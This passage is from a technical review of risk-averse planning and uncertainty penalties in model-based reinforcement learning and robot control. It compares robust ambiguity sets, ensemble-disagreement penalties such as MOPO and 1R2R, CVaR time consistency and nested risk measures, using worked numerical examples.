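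It isn't clear how much of this clearance comes from the ambiguity set. The robust controller's objective has an additional term, with a negative weight, that rewards distance from the obstacles. Changing this weight from −0.12 to −0.20, with ε and δ unchanged, increased the average clearance at every obstacle. Fang and colleagues argue that a wider fixed margin would not be enough, because a disturbance could push the car inside the margin and make a hard constraint impossible to satisfy. They didn't compare such a margin with the robust controller in the simulations.

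They also prove recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. If the measured state makes the problem unsolvable, the controller instead plans from the state it predicted one step earlier. The computer can therefore always produce a plan, but that plan may not be safe from the car's actual position.

### Ambiguity sets that shrink with data

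If only a few physical constants are uncertain, the planner can learn them while it operates. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a probability distribution over the unknown constants and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. The ambiguity set is a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. The planner minimises the expected cost under the worst constants in this range. This makes it cautious about epistemic uncertainty, but it remains neutral about aleatoric uncertainty because it averages over ordinary noise.

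Li and colleagues prove that the distribution converges to the true constants if their initial probability is above zero and the system visits states where the candidates can be distinguished. Under further conditions on the costs, the controller then stabilises the system. The proof covers a finite or infinite list of candidate values, but not a continuous range.

The guarantee also assumes that the true value stays inside the set. But a 90% interval can exclude the true value, and later data can't bring it back because the set in this method can only shrink. The practical version of the planning problem also lets the worst-case constants change from one step to the next, although a real pole's mass stays the same. This makes the calculation easier but adds caution against changes that can't happen.

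Each controller had 50 simulated trials at swinging up and balancing a pole of unknown mass and length. The new method had the lowest total cost and tracking error. It also violated the angle limit fewer times than a planner that averaged over the possible masses and lengths. A controller that guarded against a fixed range of these values had the fewest violations, but the highest cost.

The averaging planner had a higher average cost than the cautious one, which is surprising because it is designed to minimise average cost. All the controllers planned only a quarter of a second ahead, so the cautious planner may have done better partly because its caution compensated for the short horizon.

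### How large should the set be?

The main objection to robust planning is that the worst distribution may be absurd. A KL limit of d allows any event to become certain if the model gives it a probability of at least e^−d. At the largest limit that Nishimura and colleagues used, 32.02, even an event with a predicted probability of 1 in 80 trillion can become certain. They warn that a larger limit could make the planner overly conservative and hurt its average performance. The worst distribution also differs from plan to plan. If a robot considers passing a pedestrian on one side, the worst case is that the pedestrian steps to that side. Both sides can then look dangerous even though the pedestrian can't block both. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a robot in a crowd froze when θ was too high.

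Data can give the size of the set a statistical meaning, as a confidence limit on the crash rate. Suppose the 2% crash rate for plan B comes from 2 crashes in 100 recorded runs. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 6.2%. At that rate, plan B has an expected cost of 13.67, so a robust planner picks plan A. Entropic risk with θ ≈ 0.013 has the same worst-case crash rate. With 200 crashes in 10,000 runs, the upper limit falls to about 2.25%, and the planner still narrowly prefers plan A. With 2,000 crashes in 100,000 runs, it falls to 2.07%, and the planner picks plan B. The planner becomes less cautious as the data accumulate, which answers part of the objection.

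The experiments mostly set the radius in other ways. Beklaryan and colleagues tried a range of radii in each simulated task and kept one that balanced collisions and cost well. They state that the chosen radius carries no statistical guarantee, and suggest calibrating it on prediction errors from separate data. Fang and colleagues treat the radius as a tuning parameter. Tuning the radius until the robot behaves well is open to the same criticism as setting a crash cost by trial and error.

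Li and colleagues do derive the set from data, but in their experiment the controller with the fixed range moved so cautiously that its estimates of the pole's mass and length were much less accurate than the other controllers'. The race car could have the same problem. If the planner always picks plan A, the car never takes the corner at speed, and the planner gets no new evidence about how often plan B crashes.

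## Does predicted uncertainty show where the danger is?

Although both planners are designed for caution, RAZER rewards plans that enter unfamiliar states, while Radic Webster and Flach's planner penalises them, so at least one of the two seems to be using the wrong sign for unfamiliarity.

Researchers also disagree about whether predicted uncertainty has much to do with harm. A model can be very uncertain about where a robot will stop in an empty field, where it can safely stop anywhere, and almost certain about a path that runs into a wall.

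### Seeking or avoiding the unknown

Epistemic uncertainty shows where more data would help, so whether an agent should seek or avoid it depends on whether the agent can collect more data. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) tried both in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. In one set of experiments, their program chose which measurements to add to a training set. On a simulated system with complicated noise, choosing the points with the highest epistemic uncertainty gave a log-likelihood of 1.18 on test data (higher is better). Choosing the points with the highest total uncertainty gave 0.57, because the total includes randomness that no amount of data removes. In their control experiments, where the data was fixed, they penalised epistemic uncertainty instead.

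*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) makes the same distinction. An agent that can visit an unfamiliar state corrects a wrong prediction about it by going there, but if the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset, the error stays in the model and the agent may base its whole behaviour on it.

A deployed controller falls between these two cases, because it can't choose its training data but still observes what happens. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) use a two-armed slot machine to argue that penalizing uncertainty can be a mistake here. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and all the recorded data comes from arm 0. The ensemble's uncertainty about arm 1 is about ten times larger, so an agent with a large enough penalty plays arm 0 for all 100 rounds, however good arm 1 is. Without the penalty, the agent learns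 to try arm 1 briefly and then keep whichever arm pays more. On average, ten trial rounds lose three payouts if arm 1 pays 20% of the time, while never trying it loses 30 if it pays 80% of the time.

The example assumes that mistakes do little harm. If arm 1 were the fast line through the corner, the first trial could wreck the car. The example also assumes that the agent can react to what it observes. A planner that compares open-loop plans assigns no value to information, so removing the penalty wouldn't by itself make it try arm 1.

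### Separate weights for noise and ignorance

In their control experiments, Depeweg and colleagues gave each kind of uncertainty its own weight. Let C be the total cost, cₜ the cost at step t, and W the weights of a network drawn from the networks that fit the data. The score of a policy is

E[C] + Σₜ √(β² Var_W(E[cₜ|W]) + γ² E_W[Var(cₜ|W)])

The β term is the variance between networks, and the γ term is the variance within them. TS∞ makes the same split possible. Here the split applies to the cost at each step, whereas RAZER measures spread in the state.

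Suppose the true system is equivalent to one of these networks, and the model gives each network the right probability of being the true one. Then the expected squared gap between the real and predicted average cost at step t equals Var_W(E[cₜ|W]), the variance in the β term. Penalising this variance steers the policy towards behaviour whose cost the model can predict.

Depeweg and colleagues trained policies on fixed data from two simulators. On an industrial benchmark, a policy trained without either penalty did well in the model but had a much higher cost in the simulator. With β = 4 and γ = 0, predicted and real costs were close and the real cost was lower. Adding a penalty on noise (γ > 0) made the results worse. On the wind turbine simulator, γ = 7.5 gave the best results. They attribute this to turbulence, which strongly affects the cost in noisy states.

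The right weights therefore differed between two machines, even though the penalties applied to cost rather than the state. The comparison covers average cost and how well the model predicted it, so it doesn't show which penalty prevents rare disasters.

### MOPO and learning from fixed data

MOPO trains an ensemble on recorded data, generates short rollouts from recorded states, and trains a policy on them. At every rollout step it adds λu(s, a) to the cost, where u estimates the model's error.

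Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the ideal version. Suppose u is never smaller than the true error in the predicted next state, and λ is large enough to convert that error into future cost. A policy's penalised cost is then at least as high as its true cost. Let U(π) be the expected total of u over the imagined rollouts of a policy π. If π̂ is the policy with the lowest penalised cost, then for any π,

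true cost(π̂) ≤ penalised cost(π̂) ≤ penalised cost(π) ≤ true cost(π) + 2λU(π)

One λU(π) is the penalty, and the other allows for a model that overestimates the cost of π. If π is the behaviour in the recordings, U(π) should be small, so the learned policy should do about as well as π or better.

The working version doesn't satisfy the assumption. Its u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which may be smaller than the true error. Nor does u measure disagreement between the networks, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style penalties that way. A predicted standard deviation normally represents noise in the system, but the robot simulators in the main tests are deterministic, so a large value there probably means the network fitted the data poorly.

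Yu and colleagues compared this penalty with one based on disagreement and with no penalty. The figures are average rewards, so higher is better.

| Task | No penalty | Predicted standard deviation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, same task as the recordings | 6,409 | 6,406 | 6,449 |
| Two-legged walker, same task as the recordings | 1,421 | 1,916 | 1,924 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | −981 | 4,017 | 3,577 |
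| Four-legged "ant", running at a 30-degree angle | 19 | 2,531 | 2,256 |

The penalties mattered most when the robot had to do something new, such as jump after learning from recordings of running. The jumping result is uncertain, though, because without a penalty, rewards had a standard deviation of 5,625 between runs, and MBPO, the unpenalised method that MOPO builds on, averaged 2,971. The penalties also couldn't make up for missing data. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO's average reward was 841, about the same as that of the average recorded run.

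Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that such penalties may help for a different reason. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which removes all model error and reduces the penalties to zero. Scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets, although they should have improved if model error had been the main problem. On one walker dataset, the score fell from 87.7 to 7.2, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

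The failure comes from how these methods handle the end of a rollout. They simulate a few steps and then add a learned estimate of all later reward. Some states can occur only at the last step, so training uses their estimates but never corrects them. The policy then learns to seek out the states with the most overoptimistic estimates. In a small test problem, Sims and colleagues fixed the failure by correcting the estimates for these states, which made up 0.4% of all states. Such states tend to lie far from the data, so an uncertainty penalty happens to steer the policy away from them.

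PETS adds up costs over its horizon and has no learned estimate at the end, so it wouldn't get this accidental benefit. This makes MOPO's results weaker evidence for penalties in PETS-style planners than they appear. Sims and colleagues treat model error as a real but separate problem, and point out that models of these benchmark robots are unusually accurate.

Ni and colleagues dropped the penalty in their full method, NEUBAY. It averages over the ensemble and uses disagreement only to decide when to end a rollout, often after 64 to 512 steps. Long rollouts reduce the overoptimism because less of the total depends on the learned estimate. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY roughly matched the leading cautious methods and set records on seven. It did best on low-quality data, where the recorded behaviour is least worth copying. Disagreement is useful here as a sign that the prediction has become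 unreliable, whether or not the state is dangerous.

Penalties remain in use for real robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO with proximal policy optimisation and penalises epistemic uncertainty.

### One risk measure for both

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) argues that a planner should avoid a bad outcome whether it comes from noise or from ignorance. Its algorithm, 1R2R, also learns from fixed data. At each imagined step, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble and ranks them by their estimated future cost. In the CVaR version, it continues the rollout from one of the states in the worst fraction α. Noise and disagreement within the ensemble both spread out the possible states, which makes the worst ones worse.

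Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ_A, the networks' means have a standard deviation of σ_E, and both are Gaussian. If the future cost changes by K for each unit of change in the state, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is

mean future cost + 1.75 × |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

RAZER's and MOPO's penalties lack the factor K. In an empty field, where the stopping place doesn't affect the cost, K is zero and uncertainty adds nothing. However, K comes from a learned estimate of future cost, which may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

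Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on a task of converting 100 units of currency before a deadline at a fluctuating exchange rate. The worst 10% of runs earned an average of 64.0, compared with 31.4 without risk aversion, while the overall average fell from 99.7 to 78.8. With a single network instead of an ensemble, the worst 10% still earned 61.3, so most of the benefit came from avoiding noise. Deterministic robot tasks have no noise to avoid, but training without risk aversion failed to converge on some datasets, so the benefit there presumably came from avoiding states outside the data.

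The method did badly on some recordings that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. With strong random pushes on the walker, the method's worst 10% of runs scored 10.8, compared with 60.2 for a method that ignores risk. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of uncertainty may need separate weights, as in Depeweg and colleagues' method, if the model estimates one kind poorly.

### A navigation task where the penalty failed

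The methods so far all assume that avoiding uncertainty tends to avoid harm. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot in an arena 10 metres square. The robot has to reach a goal at least 4 metres away, past eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses its surroundings with 32 laser beams that reach 5 metres, and it can't directly observe how the obstacles are moving. A collision ends the run.

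The planner draws 50 sequences of ten actions and executes the first action of the one with the lowest score:

predicted final distance to the goal + a small charge for effort + λR

Wang kept the model and planner fixed and changed only the risk term R:

- Disagreement is the spread of the ensemble's predicted states, averaged over the plan.
- Minimum distance is the shortest predicted laser reading along the plan, with a minus sign so that closer obstacles cost more. The calculation holds the obstacles at their current positions.
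- Time to collision is the number of steps before an obstacle comes within 0.4 metres, also with a minus sign.
- The learned predictor is a small network that estimates the probability of a collision at each step. Wang trained it on about 50,000 examples, labelled by whether a collision followed.

Each setting faced the same 200 starting situations.

| Collision rate (%) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
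|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Learned predictor | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| Time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Minimum distance | 26 | 4 | 1 |

The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 runs. A standard test that treats the two sets of runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance could explain the rise. Both sets started from the same situations, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but Wang reports one only for the comparison between the disagreement penalty and the learned predictor (p < 0.0001). The results clearly show that the disagreement penalty was far worse than the alternatives, but there is weaker evidence that it was worse than no penalty.

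Wang's explanation is that disagreement and danger occur in different places. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.108, so one accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Once the robot has seen a moving obstacle, the obstacle's path is easy to predict, so the networks agree about it. They disagree more in open areas with little training data. A penalty on disagreement can therefore push the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps. The correlations by region need some caution, because Wang defines closeness as minus the laser distance, which can't be positive, but calls a state "near" an obstacle when closeness exceeds 0.8.

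Another comparison used pairs of states, one labelled as a collision and one not. Disagreement was higher for the collision in 60% of pairs, against 50% for a random guess. The learned predictor identified the collision in 97% of pairs, and minimum distance did so in all of them. Minimum distance has an advantage because the simulator defines a collision by the distance to an obstacle. Disagreement was a weak indicator of collisions overall, which is a good reason to expect little help from the penalty. If the harm is real, explaining it depends on Wang's account of open spaces and gaps.

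The most important limitation is that the planner's score contains no collision cost when λ = 0. The three successful terms supply one, while disagreement had to serve as a proxy for it. Supporters of expected cost could fairly read the experiment as evidence for including collisions in the cost. Wang did not test adding disagreement to a distance term, which would be closer to how RAZER uses uncertainty.

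Wang's appendix contains many robustness tests, including CEM and MPPI planners, different amounts of training data, image-like observations and a pendulum with hidden damping. Nearly all of them test a separate claim, that more accurate models don't necessarily lead to better plans. The evidence against the penalty itself comes from a single task, where collisions still rose with λ when Wang changed the penalty's scale by 50% in either direction.

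Wang limits the conclusion to tasks where the robot can't observe everything relevant and where a small change in its path can turn a safe outcome into a failure. In fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics, Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better.

### Calibration over a whole rollout

All four of Wang's models estimated their uncertainty well, in the sense that they were calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated model gives a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time, and its 90% regions should contain the real outcome 90% of the time.

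A model can be calibrated and still be useless for choosing between plans. Suppose half of all plans never crash and the other half crash 4% of the time. A model that predicts a 2% chance of a crash for every plan is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction doesn't distinguish the safe plans from the dangerous ones. Similarly, if a model's predictions of the robot's next state are calibrated, the predicted uncertainty still may not be greatest near obstacles.

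A model can also be calibrated for one step and badly wrong over a rollout. Suppose each step adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres to a car's sideways position, and the model predicts this correctly. If it treats the errors as independent, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.32 metres after ten steps, and a 90% region that extends 0.52 metres to either side. But if the cause is a wet track, the error is the same at every step of a run. The real standard deviation is then 1 metre, and the region contains the car only 40% of the time. TS∞ can represent such lasting errors because it keeps each particle on one network, but only if the networks differ in the right way.

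An engineer can test rollouts on recorded runs held out of training by giving the model the same starting states and actions. The engineer then counts how often the real state falls inside the predicted 90% region at each horizon. A risk-averse planner also needs this test for the total cost, which should exceed its predicted 95th percentile in about 5% of runs. Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the persistent problems of world models, so a model that passes the test at one step should still be tested at fifty.

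A model that passes can still fail once a planner uses it, because the search favours plans whose cost the model underestimates, just as it favours plans with lucky samples. If 500 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 7.

An uncertainty penalty can make this worse if the model underestimates its error for some plans. Suppose that for five of the 500 plans, the model reports an error of 0.1 when the real error is 3. Without a penalty, the lowest estimate among those five averages 6.5, and the lowest among the other 495 averages 7.0. If the planner adds twice the reported error, the averages become 6.7 and 9.0. Because the penalty falls mainly on plans whose error the model reported accurately, it makes the planner more likely to choose one of the five.

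In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how reliable uncertainty estimates are under this kind of selection. They trained policies in a learned model without a penalty and picked the five whose performance the model overestimated most. Then they replayed the imagined steps in the real simulator to find the model's true errors. For comparison, they tested the model on ordinary recordings from other policies.

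On the half-cheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.82 on ordinary recordings and 0.61 on the exploited rollouts. On a one-legged hopper, it was 0.79 in both cases. The estimates were therefore less reliable on the half-cheetah when the policy exploited the model, but still informative. Two other uncertainty measures from earlier methods had almost no correlation with the error on the half-cheetah, even on ordinary recordings. Lu and colleagues also found that good penalties correlate more strongly with model error than with distance from the data, and can be small in very unfamiliar states.

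### What separates the successes from the failure

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the penalties were meant to prevent different harms. MOPO's penalty discourages reliance on wrong predictions, and uncertainty is a reasonable guide to where predictions are wrong. Wang's is meant to prevent collisions with obstacles, whose movements the model may predict well. Uncertainty can therefore correlate at 0.6 to 0.8 with model error, as in Lu and colleagues' tests, and at 0.1 with closeness to an obstacle.

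It also matters where the noise is. The wind in RAZER's BridgeMaze blows on a narrow bridge over lava, and turbulence raises the cost of running a turbine, so avoiding noise also avoids harm in both cases. In Wang's arena, much of the disagreement is in open space. Penalizing spread in the predicted state can work where noise and harm coincide, but a designer who doesn't know whether they do has more reason to measure spread in the cost.

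The accuracy of the uncertainty estimates also matters, as Marques and Berenson's corrected variances showed. Their planner and RAZER both penalized failure separately and used uncertainty as a supplement, whereas in Wang's experiment uncertainty had to take the place of a failure penalty.

Wang proposes checking any risk signal against recorded outcomes before a planner uses it, and rejecting the signal if its correlation with those outcomes is below 0.3 or it ranks fewer than 65% of pairs correctly. Ensemble disagreement would have failed both tests in the arena. The check requires recorded failures, as do Wang's collision predictor and CARL, which uses labelled catastrophes. If plan B crashes 2% of the time, 500 recorded corners would contain only about ten crashes. The designer would also need to repeat the check on the plans the planner chooses, because a signal that works on ordinary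 driving may fail on plans selected for scoring well on it.

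## Judging risk over a whole trajectory while replanning

A controller that replans evaluates the same future many times as it approaches. Even if its predictions are accurate, the CVaR ranking of two options can reverse between the start of a trip and the halfway point.

Suppose a fair coin flip determines where a robot goes. Heads leads to a node where the rest of the trip has a cost of 10. Tails leads to a bad node, where the robot must choose between a sure cost of 100 and a gamble whose cost is 80 with probability 0.8 and 150 with probability 0.2. The planner minimises CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, with α = 0.5.

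| Choice at the bad node | CVaR from the start | CVaR at the bad node | Expected cost from the start | Expected cost at the bad node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure cost | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Gamble | 94 | 108 | 52 | 94 |

At the start, the worst half of the outcomes is the whole tails branch, so the gamble scores its plain average, 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 150 = 94. At the bad node, the heads branch no longer counts. The worst half now consists of the 150 and only some of the 80s, which gives (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 80)/0.5 = 108. The robot plans at the start to gamble but changes its plan at the bad node, even though the original plan allowed for everything that has happened.

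The ranking of choices by expected cost can't reverse in this way. The expected cost from the start is half of 10 plus half of the expected cost at the bad node, so whichever choice is better at the node is also better from the start.

The reversal can leave the robot worse off by its own risk measure. Suppose it could have avoided the coin toss for a certain cost of 97. The planner scores the toss at 94 and accepts it, but after tails it takes the sure 100. The CVaR of the robot's actual behavior is therefore 100, worse than the 97 it turned down.

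A risk measure is time consistent if it rules out such reversals. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the usual definition. If two plans have the same immediate cost, and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step onwards, whatever happens in between, then the first must also be no riskier when judged now.

Robust planners can break this rule too. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which two coin tosses cost 100 if their results differ and nothing if they match. The probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the planner assumes the worse of the two. Before the first toss, both values give a 48% chance of different results, so the expected cost is 48 and the planner prefers the tosses to a sure cost of 50. After the first toss,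 whichever way it lands, the worst case is a 60% chance that the second result differs. The worst-case expected cost is now 60, so the planner prefers the sure cost of 50.

### Nested risk measures

The standard remedy is to apply the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. If Zₖ is the cost at step k and ρₖ is the risk measure for what happens between steps k and k + 1, the score is

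Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρₙ₋₁(Zₙ) …))

Each ρ applies to the next cost plus the risk that remains after it. In the example, the planner scores the bad node first and gets 100 for the sure cost and 108 for the gamble. It then takes the CVaR of a fair coin toss between 10 and that score, which is again 100 or 108. The planner therefore prefers the sure cost at both times, and it would accept a cost of 97 to avoid the toss if it could.

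*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Singh, Chow and colleagues, 2017) cites a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form. This form is the Bellman equation with a risk measure in place of the expectation, so dynamic programming still works.

The CVaR of the total cost doesn't have this form. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) consider coherent measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the cost. Among these, only the expectation and the worst case equal a nesting of measures of the same kind. This result doesn't apply to entropic risk, which isn't coherent. Its exponential turns a sum of costs into a product, so applying it step by step with a constant θ gives the same number as applying it to the total. At the bad node,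 the gamble scores 98.5 with θ = 0.01 and 103.8 with θ = 0.02, so the planner gambles only with θ = 0.01. For each θ, it makes the same choice when planning from the start.

Consistency also depends on how the controller measures risk at later steps. Shapiro and Li take any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, and construct later risk measures under which it remains optimal. For CVaR, *Beyond CVaR* (2025) gives the right α at a later node as the original α times a factor ξ. In the example, ξ is the factor by which the worst-case distribution raises the node's probability. The bad node's probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so ξ is 2 and the new α is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With α = 1, the robot minimises expected cost at the bad node and gambles, as it had planned. However, according to *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a study of financial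 hedging, the sequence of values is hard to derive in practice.

Time consistency only requires the controller's later judgements to fit its earlier ones. Either taking or refusing the gamble can meet that requirement, so time consistency doesn't show that the robot should refuse.

### Stability under nested risk

A stronger practical argument for nesting is that it allows proofs about the whole controller. Singh and colleagues studied linear systems whose dynamics switch at random among a finite set of possibilities. Before the controller starts, they compute a region around the target and a simple feedback law that keeps the state inside that region under every possible disturbance. Each plan must end in the region.

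After executing the first action of such a plan, the controller can always follow the rest of it and then switch to the feedback law, so the next planning problem still has a solution. Singh and colleagues also use this fallback to prove stability. The new plan is at least as good as the fallback, whose score is contained in the old nested score, so the risk falls at each step and the nested risk of the squared distance from the target shrinks exponentially. Li and colleagues also use a nested formulation to prove stability when physical constants are uncertain.

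These proofs don't make the controller fully time consistent because, as Singh and colleagues point out, MPC's horizon moves forward each time it replans. The new final step can change the best plan under any score, including expected cost.

### How caution compounds

The drawback of nesting is that each step adds pessimism to that already applied to later steps. In the coin example, the nested score of 108 is the average over the worst half of the worst half, which is the same as an ordinary CVaR with α = 0.25. With ten steps and α = 0.5, the planner's worst case can be a path on which every step falls in its worse half, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

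Suppose each of ten steps has an independent Gaussian cost with a standard deviation of 1. At α = 0.5, the ordinary CVaR of the total cost is 2.5 above the mean, while the nested CVaR is 8.0 above it. The designer would have to lower α to about 1.5% for the ordinary CVaR to be 8.0 above the mean.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, the squared distance from the target halves with probability 0.2 and grows by 10% with probability 0.8 at each step. Its mean falls by 2% per step (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.98). But in the worse half of outcomes at each step, the squared distance always grows by 10%, so the nested CVaR at α = 0.5 grows by 10% too. If the squared distance starts at 1, then after 50 steps its median is 0.04, its mean is 0.36 and its ordinary CVaR is at most 0.73, while its nested CVaR is 117. Singh and colleagues present the system as proof that their definition of stability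 is stricter than the usual one, but critics can also use it as an example of nested CVaR making a system that settles down look unstable.

In Chow and Pavone's example of two coin tosses, a nested planner scores 60 from the start. This removes the contradiction, but only by guarding against a coin that favours tails after heads and heads after tails, which a coin with a fixed bias can't do. Li and colleagues call their nested formulation "more cautious" than their original problem, which they found intractable.

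Nesting doesn't always increase the score. Suppose the robot reaches a bad node with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches a second node. It incurs a loss of 100 with certainty at the bad node and with probability 0.1 at the second. The total chance of a loss is 19%, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.19 × 100/0.5 = 38. In the nested version, the second node has a score of 20, and averaging the worst half of the first step gives (0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 20)/0.5 = 36. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) derives conditions under which a consistent measure always overestimates or always underestimates the original one.

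This makes the score hard to explain. An ordinary CVaR of 94 is the average cost of the worst half of trips, which an operator can check against records. A nested CVaR of 108 is a CVaR of CVaRs, and *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* argues that such a score is not immediately related to the measure it came from. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, report that practitioners choose simpler, inconsistent formulations for this reason, and offer an interpretation of the nested score to persuade them to use it.

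Nested CVaR, like ordinary CVaR, is unaffected by costs outside the tail. If the robot planned to incur a cost of 50 instead of 10 after heads, its nested score would still be 100. *Beyond CVaR* concludes that some optimal plans may therefore not be time consistent. Replanning largely fixes this, because after heads the robot compares 10 with 50 directly.

### CVaR of each immediate cost

In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman avoid nesting by moving CVaR inside the cost. Their planner is for robots that can't observe their state directly and keep a belief, a probability distribution over where they might be. At each step, the planner takes the CVaR of the immediate cost over this belief, then adds up the expected values of these numbers:

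V(b) = CVaR of c(x, a) over states x in belief b + γ E[V(next belief)]

where γ discounts later costs. Any planner that minimises expected cost can use this score without other changes, and it is time consistent because the outer rule is an ordinary expectation.

Pariente and Indelman prove two kinds of error bound. Once the planner has a set of particles for its belief, it can compute the CVaR of the immediate cost exactly, so the remaining error comes from sampling future beliefs. The first bound covers this error and doesn't depend on α. The second covers the difference between the particles and the true belief, and contains the factor 1/α once. For nested CVaR, the comparable factor multiplies at every step, so with α = 0.1 and five steps it is 100,000 instead of 10. These are worst-case bounds, and meeting them in theory would require more than the 200 particles used in the experiments.

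The experiments compared expected cost, nested CVaR and the new score on four simulated tasks, with α = 0.1 and 500 runs per setting. The table shows the results for POMCPOW, one of two modified tree-search planners. The last three columns give the average total cost of the worst 10% of runs.

| Task | Dangerous events, expected cost | Dangerous events, nested | Dangerous events, per-step | Worst 10%, expected cost | Worst 10%, nested | Worst 10%, per-step |
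|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation near obstacles | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 451.9 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 | 44.9 | 33.1 | 22.4 |
| Laser tag with danger zones | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 83.2 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Pac-Man | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 67.6 | 41.6 | 45.5 |

Both cautious planners clearly beat expected cost on these measures, but neither clearly beats the other. Pariente and Indelman state that their method, which uses the per-step score, has the best CVaR of the total cost on every task. However, nested CVaR does better on three of the four tasks with POMCPOW, once by only 0.1. With PFT-DPW, the per-step score does better on all four. Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner to minimise the per-step score, which favours their method.

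On the pushing task, the per-step planner's caution lowered its success rate. It reached the goal in 33% of runs, compared with 71% for nested CVaR and 64% for the planner that minimises expected cost. In laser tag, the danger zone lowers the cost by 10 with probability 0.9 and raises it by 90 with probability 0.1. These effects average to zero, so the expected-cost planner's frequent visits to the zone aren't mistakes by the measure it minimises. The penalties in all four tasks are random, so the experiments don't separate caution about hidden states from caution about random penalties.

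If the robot can observe its state and the state determines the cost, the immediate cost is known and CVaR leaves it unchanged. A car that can observe its position would then rank the reckless plan B above the careful plan A, as PETS would with enough particles.

Pariente and Indelman acknowledge a related weakness, that the score can underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory when costs at different steps are correlated. Suppose the extra costs in the earlier ten-step plan, which has a 10% chance of an extra cost of 1 at every step, all occur together. The worst tenth of trajectories then has an extra cost of 10. If the robot finds out after the first step whether they will occur, the per-step score at α = 0.1 is 1 for the first step and 0.1 for each of the other nine, or 1.9 in total. The score can also overestimate the risk. If the extra costs are independent and the robot gets no warning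 of them, the score adds up to 10, although the worst tenth of trajectories has an average extra cost of only about 2.8.

### Why open-loop plans exaggerate the spread

The robot in the coin example could wait for the toss before choosing. A planner that compares open-loop plans fixes every action in advance, so it misjudges the risk the controller will face, whichever risk measure it uses.

Let x be a robot's sideways distance from its intended path, in metres, and suppose that

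x′ = x + u + w

where u is the correction and w is random noise with a variance of 1. If the robot starts on its path and the plan fixes the corrections in advance, the noise accumulates and the variance after ten steps is 10. If each correction instead cancels the error that the robot has just observed, u = −x, only the latest noise remains and the variance is 1. Correcting half the error each time gives a variance of about 1.33.

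Suppose the robot has to pass through a gap ten steps ahead, with 2.5 metres to spare on each side. An open-loop planner predicts a 43% chance of a collision there, while the true chance with full correction is 1.2%. If the limit is 5%, the planner rejects the gap and the robot waits, even though it could pass through safely. Replanning doesn't help, because the gap is still ten steps away and the predicted risk is the same, so the robot stays stuck.

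The same thing can happen among pedestrians, whose predicted positions spread out until they cover every route. The robot can't cancel a pedestrian's movements as it can its own errors, but it will see them and can brake or turn. An open-loop plan doesn't account for these reactions. A smaller α makes the problem worse because it puts more weight on the edges of a distribution that is already too wide. Along with time inconsistency, this may have contributed to risk-aware MPPI's poorer driving under very strict limits.

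One solution is to plan over feedback policies. The planner searches for a path together with a rule for correcting deviations from it, and simulates each particle under that rule. RAT iLQR does this. The prediction is then only as accurate as the assumed feedback. If the robot measures its position with an independent error that also has a variance of 1, full correction leaves a variance of 2 instead of 1, and a planner that assumes perfect measurements will take too much risk.

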